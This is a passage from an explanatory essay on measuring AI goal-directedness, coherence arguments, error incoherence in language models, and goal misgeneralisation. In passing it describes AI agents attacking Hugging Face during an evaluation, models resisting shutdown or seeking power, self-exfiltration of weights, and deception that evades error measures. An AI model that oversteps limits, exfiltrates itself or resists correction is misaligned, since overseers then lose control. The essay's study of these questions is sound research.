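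If nobody knows the utility function, a program can search a class of them and keep the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal region without letting the wind blow it over a cliff. They widened the region from one square to four and took the best policy for each version. The score for the true reward fell as the task became easier, since doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The score from the search stayed high because it found a narrower target. The best policies all headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares explained them better than the true reward they were built to maximise.

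Instrumental goals also make a system's final goal harder to identify. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices influence a distant outcome only through some nearer state of affairs, the system scores at least as high on goal-directedness for the nearer state as for the distant outcome. They find this encouraging because observers don't have to look arbitrarily far ahead for evidence of goal-directedness. A system that aims at an outcome next week must also look as if it aims at the state tomorrow that leads to it. But this also means that a higher score for the nearer state doesn't show that it is the final goal.

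A low score can also mislead. If engineers found that the traffic controller scored low for journey time, fuel use and evenness of queues, they would have little evidence that it aims at those things, but they still wouldn't know whether it aims at something they hadn't thought to include. A high score can mislead too. Any system whose behaviour involves no chance gets the maximum score if the "outcomes" are its own actions, so a language model would look highly goal-directed towards the text it writes. The score also depends on the situations in the test. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they spend their time in different places as a result.

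Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure goal-directedness without specifying a candidate goal. They compare two ways of generating policies. The first draws reward functions at random and finds a near-optimal policy for each, and the second draws policies at random. A policy's score is the ratio of its probability under the first method to its probability under the second. They estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell which method produced a policy. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from the first method, its score is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are attached to only a few states or transitions, because a policy has to look further ahead to collect them.

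In random environments with ten states and four actions, the best clue was that reward-driven policies were less likely to stay where they were. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on maths problems, scoring some on a single random token (a word or piece of a word) in each sequence and others on every token. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activity could also sort copies trained on a different set of maths problems. It ranked the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, followed by copies scored on ten tokens and then the rest. So the training method leaves a trace that a classifier can detect. That trace may not be goal-directedness, because a model scored on one token isn't obviously more far-sighted than a model scored on all of them. Even a reliable version of this classifier would only help to tell whether a system has a target,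 not which one.

### Whether goal-directedness is an objective property

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its objections use the example of the mouse and the cheese, and some are stronger than others.

Behaviour may not show how specific a system's goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It may or may not accept cream cheese, or run to cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. For any description of a goal, someone can write another with one more condition, and both may fit the behaviour seen so far.

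Experiments can sometimes show which target a system has. A researcher can swap the cheddar for cream cheese and see what the mouse does. The same method can distinguish any two candidate targets that predict different behaviour in a situation someone can arrange. If two candidates predict the same behaviour in every situation, the choice between them doesn't matter in practice. The hard cases are candidates that predict different behaviour only in situations where nobody can safely run the test. An AI that wants to help people and one that wants their approval might behave alike until the second could get approval by deceiving them on a large scale.

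Rajcic and Søgaard also say that the definition is too permissive because of cases where success is impossible or inevitable. If the grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a cheese-seeking mouse looks the same as an aimless one. The same is true if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs. But MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero in the empty grid, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote. It is also zero for the black hole if the utility function counts only where the mouse ends up, because the least committed policy then chooses its moves at random. The remaining problem is that a zero can mean either a lack of interest or a lack of opportunity. Rajcic and Søgaard point to work by Tom Everitt and colleagues that may help, which first measures what an agent is able to do and then checks how much of that ability it uses.

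Other agents make scoring harder. If two mice compete in the grid and one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. What each mouse should do then depends on how the other decides, so the causal diagram behind the score no longer runs in one direction. Methods from game theory can handle this, but they require assumptions about whether the mice cooperate, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. It is easier to treat the second mouse as part of the environment and score only the first, but the result might not hold against a different rival.

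Researchers might try to avoid these problems by looking inside the system with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's internal state. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that someone has to choose examples of systems that have the goal before training the probe, which raises the same ambiguity about what counts as wanting cheese. Different networks may also pursue the same goal by different internal means. And part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may register only that it is looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, and infer that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it.

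Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to identify from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that goals aren't directly encoded, though they allow that the kind of probe might explain the result. The evidence is weak because a linear network that sorts points has a goal only in a very limited sense, and because Xu and Rivera got better results from activity inside a network than this test got from weights. Experiments on larger models address the question more directly.

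Rajcic and Søgaard are right that goal-directedness scores describe how well a model fits a system. Nobody can score the mouse without first choosing the candidate goals, the variables and the test situations. A score that depends on these choices can still be useful, just as speed is useful to measure even though it depends on a frame of reference. And once the choices are made, the score isn't a matter of opinion. Anyone who uses the same utility function for the 80% mouse will get 0.19, and anyone who thinks the mouse really wants warmth can calculate the score for warmth and compare.

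The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as one tool among several, provided that researchers state their assumptions and choose suitable settings. The scores are relative to the candidates tested, so it is a serious mistake to conclude from low scores on a short list that a system has no goals.

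Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI systems into realistic simulations and watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges. That would produce more varied evidence than a toy grid, but people would still have to decide which patterns to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that a simulation may not resemble the conditions in which people later use the system.

### The chess player who loses

So far the observer has assumed that a system is roughly competent at reaching its target, or at least that its mistakes are random. Without that assumption, even perfect knowledge of the system's behaviour isn't enough to identify its target.

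Suppose a chess player loses every game. She may want to win and play badly, which is what most people would assume. She may also be rational and want to lose, or want to win but be so irrational that she always picks the move that serves this goal worst, or have no preference about the result and move by fixed habits. Watching more games wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all four would still fit even if the observer knew what she would do in every possible position.

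Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in general. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting policy. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the observed policy. The chess player's moves are therefore compatible with a desire to win, to lose, or to keep her bishops on squares she likes.

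Their main concern is with machines that learn what people want in order to help them, because a machine that gets this wrong could do harm. An assistant that concluded the chess player was rationally trying to lose would help her lose. More generally, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function that behaviour alone cannot rule out and under which the assistant's shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

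When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the chess player's moves is 10,000 bits long. Running her planner on her wants produces those moves, so no complete account of the planner and the wants can be much shorter than 10,000 bits.

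The reading on which she has fixed habits is only slightly longer than that minimum, since it consists of the 10,000 bits plus a short statement that she wants nothing. A reading on which she is perfectly rational can be just as short, if the observer makes the odd assumption that in each position she values making exactly the move she does make. Her planner is then just "choose the most valued move", which takes a line of code.

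A player who wants to lose but plans so badly that it wins is about as simple to describe as one who wants to win and plans well. We can turn any account that fits a player's moves into its opposite by reversing the reward function and having the planner do the opposite of what it did before. The two reversals cancel out, so the new account predicts the same moves, and its description is at most a few bits longer. Occam's razor can therefore hardly help us distinguish wanting to win from wanting to lose.

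The reading that people favour is probably longer than any of these, because it has to specify which of her moves are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture and illustrate it with anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. In one study the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really wanted would have to get such details right. The policy doesn't determine which behaviour reflects preference and which is error, and people's judgements about this vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions.

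The length of a program depends on the programming language, which leaves a technical loophole. Someone could invent a language in which the favoured reading is a single symbol, but they would have to know that reading first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the razor still fails if we take running time into account, or if we limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function.

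An observer therefore needs assumptions beyond simplicity to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which wants are likely. A common one is that people choose better options more often and make random errors. Under that assumption, an observer would conclude that the chess player wants to lose, so it can fail badly when someone's errors are systematic. A more flexible version starts from random error and adapts the model of the planner to the person's biases. Another approach is to train a classifier on examples that people have labelled "she wanted this" or "that was a slip". This gets around the theorem because the labels add human judgement.

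The methods described earlier in this section make the same kind of assumption. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes the best action, and MacDermott and colleagues that it follows one of their most-random policies. A cheese-lover with a positive β and a cheese-hater with a negative β would both run to the cheese every time. These two mice, with their score of 0.69, are a simple example of the reversal that leaves the chess player's moves unchanged.

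Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent's internal workings may sometimes reveal a goal that its behaviour doesn't. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. Two opposite goals could explain the call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, the first version would estimate her chances from the cards and call when they were good, while the second would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call when they were poor. Reading the code would distinguish the two, but only if a variable with a name like "cards" really does represent cards. The parts of a trained network have no such names, so researchers have to establish what each part represents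 before they can read it this way.

### When the system isn't human

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Someone who watches a friend lose at chess assumes that players usually want to win, that tired people blunder and that hardly anyone plays perversely. An observer can't rely on assumptions like these when judging an artificial system.

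*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a post by Armstrong, describes a machine whose whole program fits in a few sentences. It presses one button over and over. If an outside observer presses a button marked X, the machine switches to a second button, and another press of X switches it back. After a large number of turns it shuts off. One could say that it prefers the first button and that X makes it malfunction, or that it wants to do whatever X indicates, or that X changes what it wants. We already know everything about how the machine behaves, and it shares no human nature with us that would make one answer seem obvious.

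The engineers could explain the traffic controller's behaviour in three ways. It may be competently producing a pattern of evening traffic that they don't understand, it may be trying to shorten journeys and doing it badly, or it may have many reflexes and no aim. Someone who had seen a human traffic officer make the same choices would probably think the officer was incompetent. Judging the controller the same way would rely on experience of human officers, who generally do want the traffic to move.

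The theorem matters less if the engineers only want forecasts. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the complete policy, and every reading implies the same actions. Someone betting on the chess player's next game doesn't need to know what she wants, though an assistant does. But real observers know only part of the policy, and the readings can imply different actions in the rest. The readings also differ on what would happen if somebody improved the planner. With better planning, the chess player would start winning if she wanted to win, or find quicker ways to lose if she wanted to lose.

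The engineers could therefore experiment by giving the controller better sensors and more computing power, and leaving everything else alone. If it has been trying to shorten journeys and failing, journeys should get shorter. If it has been aiming at something else, the strange evenings should become more regular, and drivers may be worse off. The experiment assumes that the upgrade improves the planner without changing the goal, which is more plausible for a new sensor than for retraining. The engineers would also have to make the controller more capable before they know what it is aiming at. They could reasonably take that risk at one junction on a quiet Sunday, but not with a system that could do serious damage.

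## Whether a capable system must have one consistent target

Giving the traffic controller more computing power can only reveal its target if it has one. According to coherence arguments, any sufficiently advanced system does. The reasoning is that an agent that makes inconsistent choices will needlessly lose things it values. A very capable agent won't do that, so it will behave as if it maximises the expected value of one utility function. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), thinks the claim originated in a 2007 paper by Omohundro. Writers who accept it usually add that such an agent will probably seek power and resources, and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. If the coherence arguments are right, anyone investigating an advanced AI at least knows there is a single ranking of outcomes to find.

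### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay a cent each time to swap for one she prefers. She starts with mushroom, and the waiter offers her pineapple, then onion, then mushroom. She accepts every offer and ends up with the pizza she started with and three cents less, and the waiter can repeat the cycle.

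No utility function over pizzas fits her preferences. It would have to give onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion, which would make onion's number higher than itself.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, turned this into a small theorem in a discussion of Thornley's essay. The theorem uses the amount an agent would pay to move from each possible world to each other one, which is negative if the agent would have to receive money. It assumes that no series of moves that ends where it began adds up to a positive payment. An agent that would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, must then demand money to go from world 3 back to world 1, because otherwise the three moves would be a money pump.

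An agent can avoid circular preferences without having a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms about lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results.

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
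- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X and otherwise Z to a 30% chance of Y and otherwise Z, and the same holds for any other probability between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

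The theorem includes nothing about losing money or being exploited. Thornley goes through the other results that writers on AI have called coherence theorems and finds that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid losses. Leonard Savage's theorem also starts from axioms about preferences. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they restrict only its beliefs, not what it wants. The complete class theorem comes closest. It states that a policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

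### Preferences with gaps

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two different ways, and that adding a small bonus to one option can tell them apart. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take either, but if you add a dollar to one, she will take that one. If you offer her a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, she may have no preference, and she may still have none when you add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. She will still choose something if she has to, so the fact that an agent makes a choice doesn't show that its preferences are complete. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, and an agent that has them can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser.

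A dealer might try to exploit this gap in her preferences. Suppose she owns the egg and a dollar, and the dealer offers her the album for both. She doesn't prefer what she has to the album, so she may accept. The dealer then offers her the egg alone for the album. She has no preference between those either, so she may accept again. She now has only the egg, though she would rather have kept the dollar too.

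She can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. She loses nothing by her own standards, and she doesn't have to decide how many dollars the album is worth.

The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes forced her to act against her preferences. Thornley proves that it never does, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming and that she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and she would have kept A because she could foresee that both remaining options were worse.

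In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences can resist those too. The diner's circular preferences are still a problem, because the argument against them relies only on her strict preferences.

Shah accepted most of this. He agreed that no theorem derives a utility function from avoiding losses alone. But he thought it odd to conclude that there are no coherence theorems, since any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its assumptions. He would rather ask why an AI should have preferences at all.

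An investigator should also expect that the choices of agents with preferential gaps can depend on what they previously gave up. Suppose two agents with the same gap follow Thornley's rule and both hold the album. One traded an egg and a dollar for it, and the other has always owned it. If each is offered the egg alone for the album, the first refuses, but the second may accept. Someone who looked only at what they held and what they were offered would think that they had different goals or chose randomly.

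### Preferences over whole histories

Shah had made a different objection in 2018. As earlier sections noted, any behaviour is optimal under some ranking. Shah gave a general recipe for constructing one. Take everything that has happened to the agent so far as its history *h*, and let *a* be an action it might take next. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

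The agent scores 1 at every step, and no policy can do better. The recipe needs a small change if the agent's run can end early, because the agent might depart from its policy once to survive and collect more points later. Giving 0 for every step after the first departure prevents this.

The recipe works for a robot that only twitches. It also works for the diner. She maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to an evening of paying to swap pizzas in a circle, so if she wanted that evening, nobody has exploited her.

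Thornley says that some agents don't maximise any utility function, while Shah says that every agent maximises one, but their functions rank different kinds of outcomes. Thornley means a function that ranks things like eggs and albums, and an agent with gaps in its preferences has no such ranking. Shah means one that ranks entire histories, including the agent's own actions, and we can only write it down if we already know what the agent does.

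The argument could work again if utility depended only on the state of the world at a given moment. The diner's swaps would then count against her, since after three of them the world is the same except that she has less money. But this restriction leaves out many ordinary values. A person may care whether she got her money by working or by theft, and her bank balance doesn't show which. Limiting utility to states therefore excludes goals that people have, but if utility can depend on histories, nothing is excluded.

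Shah's most extreme cases are less worrying in practice, because a policy that gave an arbitrary response to every possible history would need a table too large to fit in the physical universe. Any real system must therefore produce its behaviour in a more compact way. But a compact system can still lack a goal, such as a twitching robot that needs only a motor and a random number generator.

### What remains of the argument

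Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. As her title suggests, coherence arguments might show that there is pressure on a system to have a goal, even if they can't prove that it has one.

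Training is one source of that pressure. A training program that scores the outcome of a task will give low marks to a system that wastes energy going in circles, and it won't reward a system for preferring circular trades. Defenders of the coherence argument say that they had this in mind all along, and that the same pressure explains why animals mostly act as if they rank their desires. One defender cites the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked its systems during a security evaluation. The agents behaved as though they cared about results rather than an arbitrary series of moves for its own sake.

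This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on facts about training and not on a theorem. It assumes that the system's behaviour responds to outcomes, and Shah agrees that there are plausible reasons to accept this. The next section covers how training produces goals. Even if the assumption holds, the pressure towards consistency acts only where inconsistency puts the system at a disadvantage. A system that never meets a dealer offering circular trades won't lose anything by having circular preferences, and correcting them might use more resources than it would save.

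The pressure also doesn't necessarily lead to one ranking of everything. A system could pursue one outcome relentlessly in a particular task, as the Hugging Face agents seemed to, and still have gaps or conflicts in its preferences elsewhere. If a system cares about results, can foresee the trades on offer and often faces situations where circular choices leave it worse off, we should expect it to stop making those choices. This is a much weaker claim than that it has a complete utility function, and we can't infer from it what the system prefers.

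### The hot mess theory

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. People, for example, are the most intelligent animals, but they change their minds, sabotage their own plans and pursue conflicting aims.

He tested it with a survey. Four people listed 60 entities, including animals and other organisms, well-known humans, institutions and machine-learning models. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Within each kind, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

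The survey measures opinion, and the judges of coherence disagreed widely. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a crow may look less coherent than a sea anemone because people understand fewer of its actions. His question also combined how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behaviour with how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A large company may balance many goals well, so it could do poorly on the first measure and well on the second.

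In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, looked for something similar in the mistakes of language models. They wanted to know whether models fail in the same way every time, as a system with the wrong goal might, or differently from one attempt to the next.

Their measure divides error into bias and variance. Bias is the part that remains when one averages over many attempts at the same question, and variance is the part due to differences between attempts. They define

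Error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Error-incoherence is easiest to calculate for a multiple-choice question with squared error. Suppose the options are A, B, C and D, and A is correct. The correct answer is then (1, 0, 0, 0), and an answer of B is (0, 1, 0, 0), which has a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2. If a model answers B, C and D equally often, its average answer is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The bias term is the squared distance between this average and the correct answer, which is 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3. Every attempt has an error of 2, so the variance is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, or 2/3 ÷ 2 = 1/3.

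| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

A model that is always wrong but spreads its answers evenly scores lower than one that is right half the time. The model in the last row is nearly always right and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, yet it scores 0.9. So a high score can come from a single mistake made occasionally, and doesn't show that a model's mistakes differ from each other.

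Hägele and colleagues used a related measure based on the logarithms of probabilities for most of their multiple-choice results, and found the same overall pattern with squared error.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family from Alibaba. All of them can write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The researchers usually collected 30 answers to each question, three for each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt.

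They also used 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automated tests check the result. Suppose a model's code fails three tests out of ten. If it fails the same three every time, the error is all bias. If each test instead has a separate 30% chance of failing on each attempt, the average number of failures is the same but the error-incoherence is 0.7.

The researchers also asked models about matters such as their own survival and whether they would accept changes to their objectives. When the models answered in their own words, the researchers could not average the answers and compare the result with a correct one, so they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the answers varied.

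Errors became more incoherent as reasoning grew longer for every model and kind of task, with exceptions on some individual sets of safety questions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

The effect of model size was less clear. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on hard questions, but Meta's Llama 3 showed no such rise on MMLU.

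In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from many starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

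Averaging several attempts reduces variance. For the model that chooses between A and B at random, averaging four answers cuts the variance from 1/2 to 1/8 and leaves the bias term at 1/2, so error-incoherence drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The researchers confirmed this pattern with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. They point out that averaging is often impossible outside a test, because an agent can't retry after deleting a file.

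In their summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine a nuclear power plant melting down because the AI that means to run it gets distracted by French poetry.

### What the error measure can show

Critics objected that the paper used the ordinary word "incoherence" in a much narrower sense. A system's goals can be consistent even though its answers vary. A good poker player, for example, deliberately varies her play to win, because a predictable opponent is easy to beat. Consistent answers don't show that a system has a goal either, since a stopped clock always gives the same answer and has none.

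Hägele and colleagues largely accepted the complaint about wording. One of them said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they studied. They revised their summary to refer to incoherence in errors and to make clear that the measure concerns how errors divide between bias and variance, not how many there are.

One critic described a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand. Almost all of its error is variance, but the critic saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't pursue harmful goals. The researchers did not accept that this made their results irrelevant to dangerous goals. They replied that such a model would be better than one whose error was mostly bias, because when it did go wrong, it would be less likely to err in the same direction across copies and over time.

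The reply is fair if the errors are scattered, but the model in the last row of the table shows that they need not be. If B stands for copying the system's own weights to an outside server, a model that does this one time in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, even though all of its failures serve the same end. Hägele and colleagues say that a deceptive system would appear in their measure as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is true of a system that deceives on every attempt at a given task, but not of one that deceives at random on a small share of attempts or only in situations that the test leaves out.

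Another dispute is whether longer reasoning itself raises error-incoherence. Models reason longer about harder questions and also make more mistakes on them, so difficulty might explain the whole trend. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question by its median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence. In contrast, setting models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

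The comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but one critic argued that it leaves open another explanation. A question may have one wrong answer that a short, plausible argument can reach and three that a long one can reach. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the question, not because of any effect of long reasoning on the model. The settings had a modest effect in the opposite direction, which also makes it hard to claim that longer reasoning itself causes inconsistency, even though the correlation between the two is well supported.

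Critics also thought that the paper overstated the effect of model size, since consistency improved with size on most groups of questions. Hägele and colleagues replied that whether consistency improves with size depends on how one weighs the experiments, and in their revised summary they describe the relationship as inconsistent. They defend using small models to forecast the behaviour of large ones by arguing that measured trends in error have often continued across a wide range of sizes, and they trust such trends more than thought experiments.

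Hägele and colleagues knew the correct answer to each of these tasks, and they acknowledge that this leaves out open-ended and hidden goals. They also assume that the models were trained toward the right objective. If developers reward the wrong result, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable system would get closer to the wrong objective. Their findings are therefore no reason to worry less about badly chosen rewards.

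The experiments date from the summer of 2025, and models released in 2026 can complete much longer tasks. If the correlation holds for them, their remaining errors may vary even more. But a model may have to correct its own mistakes to finish a long task, which would reduce variance. Neither outcome would show whether the models have consistent goals, since a system can have a stable target and be unreliable at reaching it.

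### Utility functions fitted to language models

A more direct way to look for a single ranking is to ask a model what it prefers and check whether its answers are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of written outcomes, asked which one the model preferred, and fitted a utility function to the choices.

Since a model may choose differently when asked again, they used a method from psychology that allows for noise. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts that

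P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 point higher than y and each has a variance of 1/2, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A model with strongly circular preferences, like the diner's, would not fit any such set of numbers.

The fit was better for more capable models, and circular preferences fell below 1% in the largest ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Some of the values were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

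The finding that more capable models had more orderly preferences need not contradict the hot mess theory, because the two projects measured different things. A model can have a stable 84% tendency to choose one outcome over another and still give varying answers. A fitted utility function describes the tendency, while an error score measures the variation.

The forced choices also make preferences look more complete than they may be. The model must always pick one of two outcomes, and if it picks each equally often, the method assigns them equal utility. As with the egg and the album, an even split might reflect indifference or a preferential gap. Researchers could test this by adding a small benefit to one outcome. If the model's choices shift towards that outcome, as they would with the two pots of dollars, the fitted number is meaningful. If they stay evenly split, the model may have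 no exchange rate between the two outcomes, and the figure of ten lives for one could partly result from how the questions were asked.

Changes in wording are a more serious threat. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the cultural values language models express are highly unstable across different ways of presenting the questions. Hägele and colleagues also found instability when the wording stayed the same. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable in the set, so it doesn't show how unstable answers usually are.

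A fitted utility function can account for random switching between two answers by giving them similar utilities. It can't account for a change of format that reverses the model's average preference, unless the format is part of what the model has preferences about. Including the format would be like Shah's counting the whole history as the outcome, and the function would lose its power to predict.

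A utility function fitted to one set of questions should therefore have to predict choices in formats that weren't used to fit it. It should also predict what the model does when it has tools and a task that affects the same outcomes. If a model prefers one outcome in a questionnaire but works towards another when it acts, its answers don't reveal its target, even if they are consistent.

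## Why trained networks might acquire strange or human-like goals

Even a model with perfectly consistent preferences could prefer almost anything. Its preferences depend on its training, but training controls a network's behaviour during training much more tightly than it controls the aim behind that behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, a program uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, makes this adjustment after the network takes action *a* in situation *s*:

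change in parameters = step size × reward × ∇ log P(a | s)

The last term is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the probability of that action in that situation. The reward only sets the size and sign of the change, so a large reward pushes the network strongly towards repeating the action in similar situations, and a negative reward pushes it away. If the traffic controller earns a high reward after holding a light green, it becomes more likely to hold the green next time, whether drivers got home sooner or the queue merely formed where the sensors couldn't detect it.

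Several aims can therefore fit the same training record. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, a page of the online supplement to their book. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may not care about red barns. It may instead prefer moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, getting approving looks from the owner or seeing bright colours, and most likely it has some mixture of such preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour if the owner went on holiday or handed over grey paint.

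### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this happening in simple video games. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but the rest of the level varied so that the agent couldn't memorise a route.

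The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal didn't. If the agent had got stuck or died, that would have been a failure of capability instead. Under their formal definition, a system's goal has misgeneralised if the system earns little reward in the new setting but still counts as an agent there according to Orseau and colleagues' test.

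Counting coins alone would have hidden the problem by making the agent look partly successful. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since a player heading right often runs into the coin on the way. The trained agent may have gained the extra 3.63 points only by learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

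The original agent's exact goal is harder to identify. "Move right" fits its behaviour, but so does "go to the tall wall", because the coin had always been beside one. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured moving right. However, the system had two parts that had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The actor, which chose the moves, had learned to go in a particular direction, while the critic, which estimated how much reward to expect, had learned to assign high value to a location.

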